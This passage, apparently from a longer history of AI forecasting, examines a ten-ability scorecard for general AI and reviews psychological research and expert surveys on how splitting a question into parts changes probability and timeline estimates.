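Hendrycks, Marcus and 31 colleagues tried to list all the parts of general AI at once, defining it by ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the list to a psychological model with 16 broad abilities, from which the group dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10 points.

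| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability splits further into small tasks. For memory storage, a grader might ask the model to summarize the end of a draft novel it read the day before, or to apply a formatting rule it learned that week. Graders score the answers by hand, using whatever tests are available.

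GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment, and another 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in about three years, but that projection can hold only if abilities that had not improved at all soon begin to improve.

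The scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would surely do better on visual reasoning, given their ARC results, but their score for memory storage would depend on the grader. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten abilities come from an outside theory, while the weights, the method of combining scores and the conditions for testing memory are matters of choice. A model that saves notes to a file could answer the question about the novel, but the grader would have to decide whether it had stored a memory or looked something up.

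### An average with a zero in it

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage, yet its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. If that were literally true, averaging the ten scores would be wrong. The right total would be the lowest score, which is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

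Stricter averages don't settle the matter either. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the whole to zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced the zero with a millionth of full marks and got 16% for GPT-5. The result depends heavily on that substitute:

| Substitute for the zero, as a share of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 39% |
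| One millionth | 16% |
| One trillionth | 4% |
| None | 0% |

The geometric mean of 16% depends more on the tiny number chosen to replace the zero than on the model's abilities, because no test can distinguish a millionth of an ability from a trillionth. The geometric mean is more informative when no score is zero. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

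Fourati also supported the 24% average over many exponents by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the second ARC test. The two measures no longer agree, because GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on that test and nobody has shown that it gained lasting memory in the meantime.

The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that amnesia doesn't prevent a mind from doing every kind of work well. But an employee who forgot every customer and every correction overnight would soon lose the job, however good the other nine scores were. An average can describe how many of the listed abilities a system has, but it can't show that the system can do the full range of human work when one of those abilities is close to zero.

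Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the scorecard, nevertheless used it to predict a date. In October 2025, he and Hiscott went through the gaps and judged that ordinary research and engineering could probably close all of them except memory storage. They thought that gap needed a breakthrough comparable in size to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

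This is a full decompositional argument, and the 95% threshold makes it better than a simple average would. A system that scores zero on memory storage can't score above 90% overall, so even with full marks everywhere else, a system needs more than half the storage points to pass the threshold. If ordinary engineering closes the other gaps on time, the date depends on when somebody makes that breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott give reasons to think it is possible, including ideas AI companies are already pursuing, but no method for estimating when it will come.

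## How splitting a question changes the answer: experiments and expert surveys

Khoja split general AI into ten abilities and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split a stricter target into ten steps and gave it a 0.4% chance by 2043. They disagreed about AI, but splitting the question may also have changed their estimates. Psychologists have studied whether this happens since the 1970s, usually by asking some people about a whole and others about its parts. Splitting a question can raise or lower people's optimism and accuracy, depending on what they split and how much they know about the parts.

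### Chains of likely events

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between gambles. Some paid out on a single event and others on a series. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the main comparison, which used bags of red and white marbles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
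| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting that seven events, each with a 90% chance, would all happen to taking an even bet. They also preferred the even bet to betting that at least one of seven events, each with a 10% chance, would happen. Both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge a compound event to be about as likely as its components, so they overestimate the chance that many likely things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things does. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little. They expected people to make the same mistake in planning, because a new product succeeds only if a series of things goes right.

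The bias could mislead both optimists and sceptics about AI. Optimists who think each of eight parts is nearly certain will be too confident of getting all eight, and sceptics who see several unpromising routes to general AI will be too confident that none of them works.

Among the early cases, Strategic Computing fits the gambling experiment best, because its planners put many dependent parts on one schedule. Simon and Minsky fit it less well. The people choosing gambles knew the odds of each draw, whereas Simon was wrong about a single part before he combined anything. He predicted that computer chess would take ten years, and it took forty.

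The bias may also not always be a mistake in AI forecasting. Draws of marbles from a bag are independent, but the parts of general AI may succeed or fail together. In that case, the intuition that is wrong for marbles would be correct.

### Listing the possibilities

People tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "accidental death", though both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler built a theory of probability judgment on this finding, *Support Theory* (1994), in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out what an event includes, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, while spelling out the alternatives lowers it. A list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the others more vivid.

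Support theory predicts that a forecaster who lists many routes to general AI will judge it more likely than one who lists wars, pandemics and depressions that could prevent it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included five such events, which cut their forecast from 1.1% to 0.4%. The theory suggests that part of this cut came from naming the events separately, but the forecast would have been very low even without them.

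The effect can also reverse when the listed examples seem unlikely. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) describes an experiment in which people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. People apparently focused on the named diseases, which seemed to be rare causes of death, and neglected cancer and heart attacks.

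Adding conditions to a story is different from listing alternatives. "AI automates coding in 2027" must be at least as likely as "an AI company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December", because the longer story includes the shorter one. Yet lay people and experts often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Readers of a month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 can easily make this error, however good or bad the model behind it is.

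### Listing the steps of a task

People usually underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they remember that similar projects ran late. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tried to correct this by having people think about a project's components before estimating. In one of their experiments, which Hadjichristidis and colleagues summarize, some people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Others first listed everyone they planned to buy for, and they gave longer estimates.

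A different Christmas shopping study found nearly the opposite. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy*, people who described exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

The difference probably lies in what people wrote down. Each name on a gift list adds work, while a plan describes how the work will get done. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) explains that such descriptions focus on a few central steps and on success, and leave out interruptions and competing demands. A research program's timetable is much like the shopping plan, while a list of abilities that AI still lacks is more like the gift list. This would help explain why Japan's Fifth Generation planners and DARPA's were too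 optimistic despite their detailed plans. It also fits a small difference in the AI 2027 forecasts, where Lifland's median was 2027 when he extended a trend and 2028 when he added up gaps, although the two methods differ in other ways.

Estimates also depend on which steps are mentioned. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry on a computer. Students whose instructions mentioned the italics and boldface, which are quick, gave lower estimates than those whose instructions mentioned no steps. Mentioning the slow phonetic symbols raised the estimates, but not by a statistically significant amount. In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Estimates were longest when the instructions mentioned the first step, taking off jogging clothes, and shortest when they mentioned the last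 step, putting on the chosen outfit.

Simon's 1957 talk listed programs that already worked, which correspond to italics and boldface in the students' task. If the students' results carry over, this list would have made the remaining work seem shorter to his audience than if he had given no list.

Studies disagree about whether listing a task's components, or "unpacking" it, lengthens estimates of how long it takes. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, count six papers in which unpacking lengthened estimates and two, including one about software projects, in which it had no effect. They and Wiese and colleagues disagree about whether one 1997 paper found the effect. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, surveyed online workers about their to-do lists and found that unpacking did not reduce the planning fallacy. Carney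 (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, not from a lack of knowledge. Wiese and colleagues add that it works less well for easy components and for tasks in the distant future. For most of the forecasters in this history, general AI was a distant task and most of the uncertainty about it came from a lack of knowledge, so the effect may have been weak for them.

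Longer estimates are also not always more accurate. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each part and the whole session had lasted. On average, their estimates for the parts added up to about 19% more than the parts had taken, but their estimates for the whole session were about 15% too short. This experiment tested memory, but Roy and colleagues also review one on predicting future tasks. There, adding up estimates for the parts corrected people who would have been too optimistic and made people who had been about right too pessimistic. So adding up the parts would have helped the overoptimistic forecasters of the 1960s, but it could only have worsened the forecasts of those in the 2020s who already expected too little progress.

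### Splitting a number

Experiments on numerical estimates are closer to what Moravec and Cotra did. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who studied AI predictions), Denniston and Gordon asked 151 people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film that Americans used in 1970. One group estimated each total directly, and the other estimated factors that multiply to give it. Splitting the questions improved accuracy, most of all where people knew little, and seemed unlikely to make estimates worse.

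J. Scott Armstrong later found that it could do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten problems to 280 people and measured the factor by which each answer was wrong, so that 1 is a perfect score. These are six of the ten:

| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 |
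| Bushels of wheat the world grows per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved estimates for five of the six numbers in the millions or billions and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have no intuition for huge numbers but can often split them into quantities they do know. Splitting failed on the Argentine problem because people disagreed about each part as much as they had about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a later review of forecasting methods, still reports that decomposition reduces error by 35% on average.

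MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for decomposition to succeed: the total is hard to estimate directly, people know the parts better than the total, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If the estimates of two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

Cotra's biological anchors met the first condition easily, since nobody has an intuition about $10^{35}$ operations. They met the second only in places. She knew enough about chip prices and spending to forecast them well, but the computation that a transformative model needs was as uncertain as the date itself. Her growth rates broke the third condition, because an error in a growth rate repeats every year in the same direction. She assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and they improved by a factor of about 3. Over ten years this compounds to

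$$\left(\frac{3}{1.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}300.$$

In these experiments, people multiplied quantities, such as a population and a rate, and the researchers looked up the correct answer in an almanac. The results therefore give some support to numerical models like Cotra's, but none to lists of abilities, where the difficulty is knowing whether the list is complete and nobody can look up the answer.

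### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has run a large experiment of this kind on AI researchers, partly by accident. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and each time it asked about general AI in two ways.

The *task question* asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The *occupation question* asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to either question were told to ignore jobs such as jury service, where it matters that the worker is human, and to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt.

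| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that 21% of the researchers contacted for the 2016 survey responded. The response rate had fallen to 15% by 2023. That year, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 1,714 people the task question and 774 others the occupation question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

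Grace and colleagues calculated the dates in the table by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. These dates are not the median answers, and a minority with very late dates can make them much later. If 60% of researchers give general AI an 80% chance by some year and the other 40% give it a 2% chance, the average is only 49%, although most of the researchers think it likely. The two questions also differ much less at the 10% mark, which the average in the 2023 survey reached in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

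A gap of seventy years is still hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one complex task, so machines that could do every task better than people could do every occupation too, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons:

- *Disruption.* Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. This could account for most of the gap only if researchers thought a disruption very likely.
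- *Interpretation.* People may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered when society would adopt the machines, in spite of the instructions.
- *Examples.* Before the occupation question, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go.

If the examples caused the gap, it is an unpacking effect. Naming the hardest occupation just before giving a date for all of them is like mentioning the phonetic symbols before asking how long the formatting will take. The comparison is only suggestive, because the symbols added minutes to the estimates, while the survey gap spans decades. AI Impacts could find out whether the examples caused the gap by asking some researchers the occupation question without them.

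Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk, offers a simpler explanation. Many respondents had worked on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and had perhaps never thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they made up an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording had large effects. A result from the 2023 survey supports this. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the rest gave the chance for fixed years, such as ten or twenty years ahead. For the task question, the average reached 50% after 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second, even though the change in format did not split the question.

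When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, researchers most often chose computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). These fields are close to their own work, and people know the difficult details of their own jobs. They have in effect already unpacked those jobs, while other people's jobs look simple to them. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, though it has not yet fully automated either.

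Other surveys worded the question differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% chance, from a 2019 survey, that machines will be able to do every task or almost every task by 2060. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to automate different shares of the tasks humans do for pay. The median respondent expected 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. An extra 25 years for the last few tasks is a sensible reason to expect general AI later than the automation of most tasks, but it doesn't explain the gap in the AI Impacts surveys, where both questions covered everything.

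Researchers in the 2023 survey gave most of the 39 individual tasks on the list better than even odds of being achieved within ten years, but put general AI 24 or 93 years away, depending on the question. They evidently doubted that the list was complete, or that doing everything on it would amount to general AI. The 24-year forecast, for machines beating people at every task, conflicts with their forecast that machines would take 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The two averages can't both be right, but few individuals need have contradicted themselves, because only about 250 people answered the mathematics question, against 1,714 for the task question.

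### Was the 2016 panel accurate or lucky?

The surveys also asked when AI would reach individual milestones. In Alexander's 2023 count, the 2016 panel's predictions had been too early as often as too late. Only one result had fallen outside the panel's 90% range, because AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents.

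| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

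The 2022 panel did far worse, even though it had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived earlier than it expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside its 90% range. It gave future dates for some things that AI had already done, including the poker win of 2019, perhaps because people who saw an old achievement on a list of future milestones assumed they had misread the question. But it also put five other milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT met them when it came out three months after the survey closed.

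Alexander suspects that both panels judged how hard each task sounded instead of answering the question they were asked. In 2016 the experts put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Every date would have moved six years later if the 2022 panel had used the same distances, and none would have moved if it had kept to the 2016 predictions. The median date moved three years, halfway between the two. On this account the 2016 panel was lucky, because the medium-sounding tasks really were five to ten years away.

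The forecasts for general AI do not follow the same pattern. The answer to the task question barely changed, from 2061 to 2060, while the answer to the occupation question shifted later by 26 years. Alexander's account therefore explains the milestone forecasts better than the forecasts for general AI.

Two other facts suggest luck. The order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). Alexander's scoring also stopped in 2023, before the 2016 panel's largest known error became apparent. That panel expected AI to take fifty years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, but AI was proving them within ten. Even in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected such theorems to take 22 years and the solution of a famous open problem to take 27, but AI did both within three.

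Splitting can't explain these errors, because each milestone was a single question. It also can't explain a newer expert panel's low forecasts for AI on a set of hard programming problems. The panel expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by May 2026.
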